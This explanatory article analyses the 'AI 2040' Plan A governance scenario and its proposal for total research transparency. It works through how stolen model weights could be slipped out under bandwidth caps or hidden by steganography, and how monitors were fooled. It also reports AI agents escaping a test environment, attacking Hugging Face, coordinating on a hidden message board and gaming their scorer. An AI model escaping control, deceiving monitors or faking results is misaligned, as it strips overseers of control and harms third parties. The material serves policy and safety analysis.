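# AI governance scenarios that demand full research transparency, and whether they could work

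## Policy plans written as scenarios

In AI governance, a scenario plan is a policy recommendation written as a dated story. It assumes that governments follow the recommendation and describes, year by year, what happens. The most detailed example so far is *AI 2040*, published on 9 July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American research nonprofit. In the story, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and nearly all research on the most advanced systems becomes public. *AI 2040* calls this course of action Plan A. *First look* (2026), an Axios report on the launch, summarized Plan A's methods as a slower research timeline, more transparency from AI companies, and power spread across more companies and countries. People disagree about whether disclosure on that scale would make AI safer and whether anyone could bring it about.

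### What goes into a frontier model, and what could go wrong

Frontier models are the most capable AI systems of their time. Developers build them from algorithms, data and computing power. The algorithms are the network's design and the procedure used to train it. The data are the texts, images and practice tasks from which the network learns. The computing power, or compute, comes from many thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the network, called weights, until its outputs improve. The resulting weights are the finished model. Anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model, or retrain it to drop its safeguards. Running a finished model to answer requests is called inference.

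A researcher can often carry an algorithm out of the building in her head, but model weights are an enormous file. Plan A depends on this difference, which lets a developer publish its algorithms while keeping its weights locked up.

Its authors fear two outcomes most. One is loss of control, which is defined in various ways but roughly means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, who can no longer correct or stop them. The underlying technical problem is alignment, or making a system's goals match what people intend. Testing may not show whether a system is aligned. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI Futures Project's executive director and a former OpenAI researcher, said that a capable system with the wrong goals might notice the mismatch and hide it until hiding it no longer mattered.

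Extreme concentration of power is the danger that the AIs stay obedient, but to very few people. Kokotajlo compares superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at everything, to nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons do little for a president in a domestic political struggle, whereas superintelligence would also be effective there.

To guard against loss of control, regulators in Plan A use safety cases to judge systems before allowing them. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a developer might argue that a model cannot escape its data centre because the outgoing connection is so slow that copying the weights would take decades. The argument may be flawed, and who can look for flaws depends on what the developer discloses.

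### How the form differs from its neighbours

The AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027* (April 2025), was a forecast. The writers repeatedly asked what would happen next, without aiming for a particular ending. In a note to the scenario, two of its authors, Kokotajlo and Lifland, denied mixing prediction with recommendation and said they hoped the events would not happen. In 2026 the group announced *AI 2040* as "a recommendation, not a prediction". *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a chapter-by-chapter guide by a Japanese consultant, reports that the group itself treats only the adoption of Plan A as a recommendation, and the effects that follow as predictions. Some critics complain that readers cannot tell the hopes from the forecasts.

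A policy paper argues for measures but may leave open the order of events and how rivals would react. A treaty draft sets out obligations in legal language but does not explain how the parties came to sign. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* places the narrative "halfway between a science fiction story and a proposed treaty". That description is fair, though more than a dozen supplements contain the technical detail. The five futures in *AI Scenarios 2030*, a foresight report from the British government's science office (GO-Science), include no policy intervention, so that officials can test their own policies against them.

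The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) explains why the group chose a story. It argues that many proposals fail once someone tries to write a plausible scenario in which they make the world better. Someone who calls for the "democratic, multinational development" of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches humans in all areas) may discover that the phrase has no content. Those who want to beat China to AGI have to say what the winner does during the year before China catches up. Liability law has a different problem. In the scenario *AI 2027*, an American company must choose between continuing with a system it may not be able to control and ceding the lead to a Chinese rival two months behind, and the prospect of a lawsuit hardly affects its decision.

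The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor is already doing what best serves its interests given what the others are doing. The group found a flaw in its draft this way. It wanted the US and China to agree on a pause before either had a superhuman AI programmer, then noticed that a robust agreement would need verification technology that did not yet exist. So it revised an earlier chapter to include a crash programme to develop that technology, and changed its current policy priorities to match.

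Surviving this exercise is a minimum standard, as the group accepts, and isn't enough to justify adopting a plan. A story also follows one path and can't easily show which steps are doubtful, and people tend to rate events as more likely once they can picture them. *AI 2040* has a more specific limit. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that it stipulates that America chooses wisely, while every other country follows its incentives. The equilibrium question therefore tests whether China would accept the offer and whether it would cheat, but not whether Washington would make the offer. Still, Larsen (2026) wrote in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that nobody had publicly gamed out any rival plan in nearly as much depth.

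### From four measures to total transparency

The disclosure proposal grew over about two years. In October 2024, Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed four transparency measures in TIME. Companies would tell the public when a model in development reached a major new capability, publish the goals and rules they train models to follow, publish their safety cases, and protect whistleblowers. None of these measures required companies to publish the research itself.

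In spring 2025 the AI Futures Project published "Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical", in which Kokotajlo argued against secrecy because it risks both loss of control and concentration of power. *AI 2027*, published the same spring, illustrates the concern. Its leading company uses an unreleased system to speed up its own research fiftyfold while unsure whether that system is aligned, so the decisions that matter concern a model the public has never used. *AI 2040* later proposed publishing almost everything except the weights. Thomas Larsen began the project and had the final say on its content; his co-authors were Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. The group followed it with tentative proposals for domestic regulation in August 2026 and a one-page policy summary in September, and Kokotajlo testified before a US Senate subcommittee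 on 30 September.

Other scenario work requires much less publication. In the second, happier ending of *AI 2027*, the leading company slows down and brings outside safety researchers into its project, but keeps the project closed to the public. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, presents five scenarios that range from a plateau in capabilities to an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research and each generation speeds up the next. The think tank wants governments to deepen their technical expertise, make policy faster and improve their foresight. A ministry with more experts would presumably want more information from companies, but that falls short of opening the research to everyone.

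### Plan A by date

In the story's version of 2027, AI agents form a second American workforce, and Congress passes an AI Transparency Act that changes little. By 2028, AI is the largest issue in the presidential election. Without decisive action, superintelligence would arrive in 2030.

In 2029 the new president proposes a joint regime to China. China accepts because it has its own fears of social disruption and rogue AI, and because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare their major purchases and sales of chips, and each side sends inspectors to the other's sites. New training runs stop, but customers can still use existing models. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, one of the scenario's supplements, puts this halt at about six months. By the end of the year most of the world has joined, and the members form the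 Consortium, which decides what kinds of AI development the deal allows. Each country regulates its own companies, rather than leaving this to a world regulator, and all of them can check on one another.

Research restarts in 2030 in monitored data centres. Existing companies still train the models, under a ceiling on capability that the two governments raise together. Despite the slowdown, the American economy grows by about 50 percent in a single year in the 2032 chapter. In 2035, when the best systems equal or surpass top human experts in every field, the Consortium stops raising the ceiling.

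The purpose of the arrangement is the five years that follow, when large numbers of expert-level AIs work on alignment inside guarded data centres. AIs from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to human monitors. The plan assumes that these AIs cannot get out, but not that they are trustworthy. In 2040, once researchers are satisfied that the AIs are aligned, governments hand over some ultimate safeguards, such as control of nuclear weapons, and a careful advance to superintelligence begins.

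The final date is more flexible than the title suggests. Alexander writes that the climb starts so soon after the handover only for narrative flow, and that the AIs should have until 2100 if they ask for it. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment stayed unsolved. He also estimated a roughly 15 percent risk of total catastrophe even with Plan A in force, and said that, all things considered, he does not expect the world to solve these problems in time.

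### The four principles

Three of the four principles behind the Consortium's rules for the 2030 restart are buying time, total research transparency, and broad diffusion of AI. Buying time means keeping AI research at roughly a regular pace instead of letting AI speed up its own development. Under total research transparency, companies publish how they train their models and what goes on in their research clusters, while customers' conversations stay private. Broad diffusion means that dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. Kokotajlo thinks this follows from the first two principles, because laggards will close the gap if progress is slow and the methods are public.

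The fourth, reversibility, addresses a problem that the others create. Chips accumulate during a slowdown, so if the deal collapsed after some years, the race would resume with perhaps ten or a hundred times the compute and run faster than before. The Consortium therefore arranges for the data centres built under the deal to be lost if the deal fails. China builds its new ones in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia, each within reach of the rival's forces, and each side would destroy its hardware rather than let the other seize it. The plan's term for this is mutually assured compute destruction. Transparency makes the arrangement more necessary, because nobody can take back a published algorithm. For the same reason, the Consortium tries to get most improvement from larger training runs and as little as possible from new methods.

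### The alternatives

The scenario branches in 2029, with four other paths sketched as Plans B, C, D and S. Under Plan B, the United States sabotages China's AI projects and uses the time gained to work on safety. Plan C leaves the matter largely to the leading American company, which uses part of its lead for safety work; a variant, C+, adds domestic regulation. Under Plan D, the race continues at nearly full speed. Plan S shuts down large-scale AI research and development, at least for some years.

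Lifland estimated how each plan would turn out if the United States attempted it from early 2029. The table gives his figures as Hamamoto reports them. "Takeoff" here is the time between an AI that can automate programming and one capable of seizing control. The last column gives the range across five of the authors.

| Plan | Takeoff | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Odds that it happens |
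|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown, public research | about 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage | about 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | about 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: burn the lead | about 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: race | about 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

These are the judgements of people who favour Plan A. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, though he is confident that A is substantially better than B, C or D. Estimates of the odds of Plan A happening also vary between sources, and the summary of Kokotajlo's interview gives 5 to 20 percent. The overall pattern is more informative than any single figure. Estimated safety rises with the length of the takeoff, so most of Plan A's advantage comes from time. Other factors also matter in the estimates, since C scores well above D even though its takeoff is barely longer.

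Plan S has no row in this comparison, though the authors are more sympathetic to it than to any other alternative. They object that a halt would not last. The START arms treaties between Washington and Moscow broke down after about thirty years, and a halt that failed in the same way would restart the race, perhaps in worse conditions. They also expect that hidden projects would continue during the halt and that better chips would bring dangerous training runs within reach of smaller groups. In a passage from the scenario that hardlyworking1 quotes in *Executive summary*, the authors recommend S to readers who think the deal is stable and that more capable AIs would not help much with safety early on, and A to readers who think the reverse.

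Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates a halt, takes the other side. In remarks collected by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he called the scenario the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but expected humans and AIs working together on alignment to converge on wrong answers. He saw Plan A's main promise as the possibility that it would produce evidence alarming enough to move world leaders to Plan S. The two camps are closer than the plans' names imply, since the version of Plan S preferred in Plan A resumes development after several years of thought, and Plan A itself opens with a halt. They differ over what to do once the halt is in place, and there is little to disclose unless large-scale research starts again.

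## What total research transparency would disclose and withhold

In the scenario, large training runs resume in 2030, and companies have to carry them out in public. The rules, which the AI Futures Project describes in the AI 2040 Transparency Plan, cover nearly all research at every frontier project, including algorithms, code and documentation. In Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), Kokotajlo summarizes this as transparency about everything except the model weights. That is slightly too broad, because companies would also withhold much of their training data and a few other things.

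### What the public could see

The public part covers how companies make a model. Anyone could read the training code and the network design, and could see which experiments and training runs were under way, with almost no delay. They could also see loss curves, which plot a model's errors during training and which researchers use to judge whether a new method is working. The prompts that researchers give to AI assistants would also be public, as would the assistants' chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Since AIs would do part of the research, a record of only the humans' work would have large gaps.

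The withheld part has four components:

- the weights
- activations, which are the intermediate numbers a network computes while it processes an input
- some of the datasets
- some hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training, such as how far each update may move the weights

The proposal keeps weights secret because a leak would greatly speed up covert projects and make misuse easier. The paper considers neither necessarily fatal, but expects that weight security will probably be necessary once AIs match top human experts. It gives no separate reason for withholding data, though that choice has a large effect because better datasets account for some of the progress in AI. The paper guesses very roughly that 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak under this regime. The figure depends on how much of that progress comes from improvements to large datasets, which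 would stay secret.

Companies used to publish some of this material voluntarily. According to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, an article on the blog Noahpinion, OpenAI released detailed information on GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data in 2020, and as late as 2022 Google published detailed scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it. These disclosures covered finished work, whereas Plan A would require companies to show work in progress, including failed experiments.

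### Where the research happens

The plan divides large datacenters into two types. R&D datacenters may run training and experiments, meaning everything needed to produce new model weights. Inference datacenters may only run finished models from an approved list, and they host consumer chatbots, robots' software and almost all AI agents. Customers can send an inference datacenter any request, but only verified model outputs may come out. The authors consider R&D datacenters much more dangerous because someone could use them to start an intelligence explosion.

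Technology companies would still own and operate the sites. Each "R&D datacenter" in the plan is a campus where several companies have their own buildings. American and Chinese auditors, helped by monitoring devices, would ensure that every building logs its activity. Séb Krier, an AI policy specialist who once worked for the British government, called the arrangement "forced IP diffusion" in a critical essay that the AI Futures Project quoted and answered in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026). The phrase is fair for algorithms, because companies would no longer be able to keep their methods secret. They would keep their buildings, weights and customers.

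The logs go into two databases on the campus. An opaque internal database stores weights, activations and the other withheld material. No human, including the company's own staff, can look at its contents directly, so some engineers would lose access they have today. A transparent internal database stores everything else, but only people inside the security boundary can read it directly. A third database is open to everyone on the internet and records all information that enters or leaves the campus.

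Suppose a researcher who works off-site tests a new way of training a model to write code. The public database records the instructions she sends to the campus. The new weights and activations from the run go into the opaque database, while the code and the transcripts of any AI assistants go into the transparent internal one. When she asks for the loss curve, the campus sends it to her and adds it to the public database. A rival company or a student in another country can then read what she tried and how it went. If they want to know more, they can request a particular file, or pay for an AI on the campus to search the internal database and write a short report, which also becomes public.

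In principle, anything in the transparent internal database can become public as soon as someone asks for it, but the plan caps outgoing information at about 1 megabyte a second to protect the weights and allocates this bandwidth by continuous auction. That is about 86 gigabytes a day, which is plenty for code and papers, and the authors expect almost all algorithms to become public immediately. Complete logs would not fit. If a million AI agents each wrote 200 bytes a second, their transcripts alone would need 200 times the available bandwidth. Outsiders would therefore know much of the research only through summaries written on the campus, often by AIs.

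The auction also has a weakness that the paper does not discuss. The winner of a slot pays for information that all its rivals receive free at the same moment, so each bidder has a reason to wait for someone else to pay. Some material that many people would like to see might never leave the campus unless a government or charity bought bandwidth on the public's behalf.

The most unusual feature is that anyone may buy computing power inside an R&D datacenter and use it on the same terms as a frontier company's researchers. Members of the public could run experiments on checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. They could repeat a published experiment on the actual model and change one condition to see what happens, rather than only read about the result. They would never possess the model, because they would send in instructions and receive only their results.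 It is unclear how many people could afford this, since frontier experiments are expensive and the proposal reserves no share of computing for academics or nonprofits.

### Three tiers of use

To keep customers' conversations out of the public record, the plan sorts the use of finished models into three tiers of risk.

AIs that do AI research are in the extreme-risk tier. They need direct access to the research computers, so they run on the R&D campus, in a cluster that inspectors have verified can only do inference. Their operators have to follow control protocols, which are procedures for getting useful work from an AI without trusting it.

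The high-risk tier covers AIs that help build robots, chips or chip-making equipment, and AIs that do research in dangerous fields such as engineered pandemics. These AIs run in inference datacenters, and operators must log their actions step by step. Everything else is lower risk, including most chatbots and most work in medicine, law or architecture. For these uses, companies may offer zero data retention, which leaves no record of the conversation. The models still refuse some requests, and software still screens for misuse. Only models behind the frontier qualify for the strictest version of zero data retention.

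Safety researchers need to see how models behave in use, so guards carry physical copies of all the high-risk logs, and some of the lower-risk ones, from the inference datacenters to the R&D campuses. The authors don't resolve where these logs would be stored. If the public database records everything that enters a campus, the logs would become public, including those from pandemic research, which the authors surely don't intend. If the logs went into the opaque database instead, no human could read them directly, including the safety researchers who need them. The design probably needs a fourth store that only named people can read.

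### How long it would take to steal a model

The cap of one megabyte a second on outgoing traffic is meant to stop anyone from copying a model's weights out of the campus, but it still allows about 31.5 terabytes a year. A model with one trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes if each is stored in two bytes. A thief who controlled the whole channel could send that file out in about 23 days. Storing each weight in one byte would halve the time but lose some precision.

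Scott Alexander estimates in Astral Codex Ten that the theft would take decades, which is much more reassuring. Using the full channel, it would take twenty years only if the file were about 630 terabytes, or roughly 315 trillion parameters at two bytes each. Otherwise, his estimate requires that the thief can use very little of the channel. A one-trillion-parameter model would take twenty years to transfer at 0.3 percent of the bandwidth, about 25 kilobits a second.

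| Parameters (two bytes each) | File size | Using the whole channel | Using 1% of it | Using 0.1% of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 2 TB | 23 days | 6 years | 63 years |
| 10 trillion | 20 TB | 7.6 months | 63 years | 630 years |
| 100 trillion | 200 TB | 6 years | 630 years | 6,300 years |

Alexander's figure therefore holds if the thief has to hide the weights in other traffic. If the thief takes over the connection, the figure holds only for an enormous model.

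The public copy of all outgoing traffic would force a thief to hide stolen model weights. If he sent out 2 terabytes of unexplained data over three weeks, rival companies and foreign governments would have the chance to notice. He would have to disguise the weights as ordinary code or reports, a technique known as steganography, which is slow because most of each file must really be what it appears to be. The defence works only if outsiders can read the traffic. If buyers of bandwidth could encrypt what they sent, stolen weights would look like any other scrambled data, so the regime would need a rule against encryption, which the proposal does not include. The public copy also makes a successful theft worse, because the disguised weights would stay in an archive where anyone who later learned how to decode them could recover the model.

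The proposal also does not specify whether the cap applies to each campus or to all of them together. If ten campuses held the same model and each had its own cap of one megabyte a second, thieves working together could take a tenth of the file from each and finish in less than two and a half days. A single worldwide cap would be safer, but it would leave very little bandwidth for the research that the regime exists to publish.

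Weights also have to leave the campus legitimately, because each new model moves to the inference datacenters once regulators approve it. That link must be fast because the file is so large. The inference sites cannot operate under a megabyte cap either, since they answer customers all over the world. They depend instead on checking that their output comes from an approved model. A thief may also avoid the main network altogether. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, lists management networks, which staff use to administer the machines, and covert channels as other ways to get weights out. Alexander has guards search people for USB drives, which is sensible because a 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket.

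Naci Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026) that taps to record traffic between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 percent of the cost of the site. Keeping the weights inside while millions of people use the model is harder. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design for sites at Security Level 5, a standard of protection against the most advanced state attackers, using hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. RAND thinks builders could start today with proven technology. But because the sites would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, it recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Plan A, however, calls for weights to be safe from the same attackers in data centres that serve almost every commercial user of AI.

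### How it differs from other kinds of openness

In its response to Krier, the AI Futures Project considers whether Plan A is closer to requiring open source or banning it. The plan has elements of both, and it is hard to tell from either label what an outsider could do.

With **open weights**, a developer publishes the finished model and anyone can download it. A criminal group that wanted a capable model with no safeguards could then retrain it to stop refusing requests, which needs little computing power. Under total research transparency, the group would have the published code but would need to train a model from scratch. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* relies on this difference in cost to justify publishing research while keeping weights secret. The group could also pay to retrain a model inside an R&D datacenter, but the altered weights would stay there and the public log would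 show the attempt. Plan A also bans new advanced open-weight models, but the ban may not be essential, since one of the AI Futures Project's authors told a critic that the plan would still work acceptably without it.

The difference in cost shrinks as training becomes cheaper. It also offers less protection against a government than against a criminal group, because a government with hidden chips can afford to train from scratch.

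**Open-source software** comes with its source code, the human-readable instructions from which a computer builds the program. A hospital that wants to be sure a program contains no back door can have its engineers read the source, build the program themselves and check that the result matches the version they were given. They could not do this with a frontier model under Plan A. The training code corresponds to the source, but most of the data are missing, and building the model means a training run that may cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The hospital would have to rely on logs to confirm that the published code produced the model it uses.

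A **model card** is a document in which a developer describes a model it has released, usually with test results and known limitations. If a company abandons an experiment halfway because the model has started deceiving its testers, it may leave this out of the card. If it never releases a model from that line of work, there may be no card at all. Under total research transparency, the experiment would appear in the logs as it ran, but someone would still have to find it among a great many others.

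Under **government-only inspection**, only officials see the research. If the inspectors were all American and Chinese, a professor in Brazil who suspected that a safety case rested on a misread experiment could write to them and hope that someone looked into it. Under total research transparency, she could read the code, request the results and pay to run the experiment again. Under filtered transparency or algorithmic security, two narrower regimes that the AI Futures Project also considers, she would get redacted reports or nothing.

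### What an auditor learns from code, data and weights

Publishing research while withholding weights makes most sense if research is the better thing to audit, as the AI Futures Project argues in its response to Krier. It says the main benefit of open-source software is that users can check it for themselves, and that training code and training data are much easier to check than weights, which are for now "an uninterpretable pile of numbers". If so, a user who worries that her AI has a hidden agenda would learn more from seeing how the company trained it than from having a copy of its weights.

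Several readers disagreed in the discussion below *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. One wrote that they would choose the weights today, because interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network is doing from its internal numbers, has a reasonable collection of techniques that need only the weights and far fewer that need only code and data. This reader assumed that the auditor lacked the resources to train a model on a large part of the data, and claimed only that nobody should be very confident either way.

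One of the authors replied that his intuition was the opposite, but admitted that the paragraph was somewhat misleading. Total research transparency would release nearly all the code but only some of the training data. Most of the data would be in the opaque database, where humans could fully audit it only by using AIs. He thought that this might still give much of the benefit. The concession matters because the original argument compared weights with code and data together, while Plan A would give the public the code and only a minority of the data. Code alone often reveals little about a model's goals, because the same training program can produce a loyal or disloyal assistant depending on the examples it receives.

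Another reader objected on different grounds. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well, takes up a growing share of the computing used in training. The model produces its practice attempts, called rollouts, during training, so an auditor has no fixed set of texts to inspect beforehand. She can read the rollouts afterwards, but she cannot learn from them how the model behaves in situations unlike its practice tasks, or whether training has favoured reasoning that the model keeps hidden. This reader thought the trained model and the reward model that scores its attempts would be more informative. A third reader doubted that anyone could design a data audit that would reveal whether OLMo, a model with openly published training data, was reward hacking, that is, scoring well without doing the task properly.

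A training record is no substitute for examining the trained model, but it can show who wanted the model to behave in a certain way and what the company tried before, which the weights don't record.

| Access to | What an auditor can learn | What she can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The finished model, by asking it questions | How it answers the questions she thinks of | Behaviour that appears only under conditions she does not try |
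| Code and experiment logs | What the developers were trying to train, and which runs they abandoned | What the network actually learned |
| Training data | Planted or biased examples | How the model extends those examples to new situations |
| Weights | Internal structure, and how the model responds to retraining | Who intended what, and why |

Plan A offers a partial way around the dispute. Because anyone can buy computing power on the campus and experiment on checkpoints, an auditor could apply some interpretability techniques to a model without holding its weights. This is valuable for studying reinforcement learning, because she could compare checkpoints from before and after a stretch of training to see what had changed. But most interpretability work consists of examining activations, which go into the opaque database that no human may look at directly. She would have to send in a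 program and receive a summary. Plan A does not specify how detailed that summary could be, and a strict limit would rule out much of the work that the first reader had in mind.

The withheld data are harder to deal with, because if only AIs can read most of the training data, the public has to trust them to report what they find. Yet the plan assumes that AIs at this stage may not be trustworthy. An AI with a hidden loyalty could fail to report the examples that gave it that loyalty. Auditors could reduce the risk by giving the same data to AIs from competing companies and comparing their reports. They could also plant known bad examples in the data and count how many the AIs flag. This would catch an AI that flagged nothing, but not one that could tell the planted examples from the real ones.

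## The argument that disclosure improves decisions about risk

The AI Futures Project argues for total research transparency mainly because it expects this to help governments and companies make better decisions about risk. The group expects regulators to face hard technical questions, while most people who have seen the relevant evidence work for companies with a stake in the answers. It argues that if more people could see the evidence, they would find mistakes that insiders had missed or preferred not to mention, and governments and companies would act on these findings. Events in 2026 provide good evidence that outsiders find mistakes, but there is much weaker evidence that anyone acts on them.

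### Who can judge a safety case

Under Plan A, American and Chinese regulators would have to agree on which capabilities are too dangerous to develop yet and which methods to ban. Suppose researchers invent a network design that learns from far fewer examples and is easier for people to interpret. It would make models more powerful and easier to check, and regulators would have to decide whether the easier checking was worth the added power. Few officials could do this alone, though the plan's slowdown would give them more time to think than a race would.

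In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo described how decisions about risk might be made without disclosure. He guessed that a new capability usually exists inside a company for three to nine months before the public hears of it. He expected only a few dozen people to be responsible for working out whether the most advanced systems were aligned. The president would lack the expertise to assess their safety case, and would hesitate to consult many outsiders because any of them might leak. Before the first atomic test, some Manhattan Project physicists worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but after some calculations and argument they concluded that it was safe. Kokotajlo expected arguments about AI with similar stakes but "fewer calculations and more speculation".

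The AI Futures Project compares three audiences for the evidence: officials alone, officials and selected experts, and everyone. A company might claim that its monitoring software catches 99 percent of an AI's attempts to break the rules, but have tested the software on examples very similar to those it used to tune it. If only officials see the evidence, they have to ask the company's own engineers whether the test was fair.

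If officials can also show a company's test of its monitor to academics and rival companies, the rivals' engineers have the expertise and a motive to point out flaws. But the government then has to choose the right reviewers, and the companies share an interest in resisting rules that would bind the whole industry. If they all test their monitors in the same flattering way, none of them gains by saying so. Publishing the test removes the need to choose reviewers. A graduate student could rerun it, and officials could use her findings.

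Kokotajlo estimated that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to safety cases and the search for misalignment. If, for example, each reviewer independently has a 1 percent chance of spotting a particular flaw, ten reviewers have about a 10 percent chance of catching it, a hundred have a 63 percent chance, and a thousand are almost certain to catch it. But if the thousand all rely on the same misleading summary, they will mostly miss the same flaws.

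### What METR was able to ask

The best evidence on wider access comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit that tests frontier models. In May 2026 it published its first Frontier Risk Report, on the danger that AI agents working inside AI companies would act against the companies' wishes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, but not the public, access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, including how their own staff used AI agents.

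METR studied what the agents could do, whether they would attempt anything harmful, and whether safeguards would stop them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

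Outsiders could hardly have reached these conclusions from public information. For example, METR concluded from the companies' descriptions of their models that none of the most capable ones could reason at length without writing the reasoning out, which makes reading that text a promising way to monitor them. A METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic for three weeks disabled or fooled its monitoring software with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also covered his notes. METR says this access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats that its earlier projects needed.

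The terms of access were restrictive, according to a METR staff member who ran the exercise. METR submitted its questions in a questionnaire, and each one needed an obvious link to misalignment, so METR had to plan its argument before seeing the evidence. It could ask whether a model used a particular worrying design, but it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers, and the companies could redact whatever they chose.

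For months, only a small group within METR could see and discuss the material. The researcher at Anthropic could not tell even his manager how the work was going. Once METR could talk to a wider range of peers, many new considerations came up.

This account is not neutral, because METR would benefit from more access, but it is specific. It also supports another of the AI Futures Project's claims, that disclosure helps with "unknown unknowns" (problems nobody has foreseen). A questionnaire only covers dangers its writer has imagined. A friend of the METR staff member compared the exercise to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owner about unlocked doors.

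A government could fix much of this without making companies publish everything. A law could let auditors ask open-ended questions and consult a hundred vetted peers from the start. METR's experience is a strong argument against letting companies set the terms of access, but a weaker argument for opening the material to everybody.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) show how long outsiders waited to learn each part of the story.

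| What happened | When | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents began the activity that led up to the breach | May | 5 August, two to three months later |
| The attack on Hugging Face reached its height | 11–13 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible | 20 July | 21 July, from OpenAI |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | by 13 July | 26 August, about six weeks later |

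Some of these delays are short, but the first public warning came from the victim, Hugging Face. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. Even after OpenAI took responsibility, details came slowly. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack.

The AI Futures Project worries that insiders know about problems and have reasons to keep quiet. In this case, the insiders had the evidence but had not noticed what it showed. OpenAI later admitted that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Under total research transparency, outsiders could have requested the agents' logs during the attack, and a rival might have spotted it sooner, but only by looking in the right place.

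OpenAI then invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study what the agents had done, and three researchers spent six days on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they were not supposed to have. Until then, people had believed that one or two agents carried out the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The researchers also corrected the usual explanation of the motive. The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer, and stealing the answers was a lesser aim.

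The investigation improved as it went on, which is some evidence that back-and-forth access helps. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. When the researchers' first drafts raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, it invited them back twice and gave them fuller records. They ended up with a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board.

OpenAI also decided what the researchers could investigate. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same investigation lists what was out of scope: how well the safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were any good. A regulator deciding whether OpenAI could safely resume its tests would need answers to these questions. OpenAI limited the published report to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the researchers' private report to the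 company had more than a hundred.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR now wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models and analyse training data. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Its May report relied partly on incidents that companies had told it about privately, and outsiders learn of such cases only if a company decides to tell someone.

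### Too much to read

The investigation is also the best available test of whether releasing huge numbers of logs would inform anyone. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them many millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. If each had five million tokens, or roughly 3.75 million words, someone who read 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 160 years to read them all. The logs of the entire frontier AI industry would be far larger.

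So the researchers gave most of the reading to AI agents, and Wijk and colleagues openly describe the problems with the agents' work. The agents overlooked a large amount of data while making an early chart and reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. They often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which made its behaviour seem more innocent. They also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the researchers struggled to check. The model the agents ran on, GPT-5.6 Sol, had accounted for about 5 percent of the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them.

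If a thousand people each ask the same AI to summarise the same logs, their scrutiny is closer to that of one reviewer than of a thousand, which weakens the case for having large numbers of reviewers. Comparing reports from competing companies' models would help somewhat, as with the training data. Publication would help most when someone already suspects a problem and knows which file to ask for.

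### More researchers and better-informed courts

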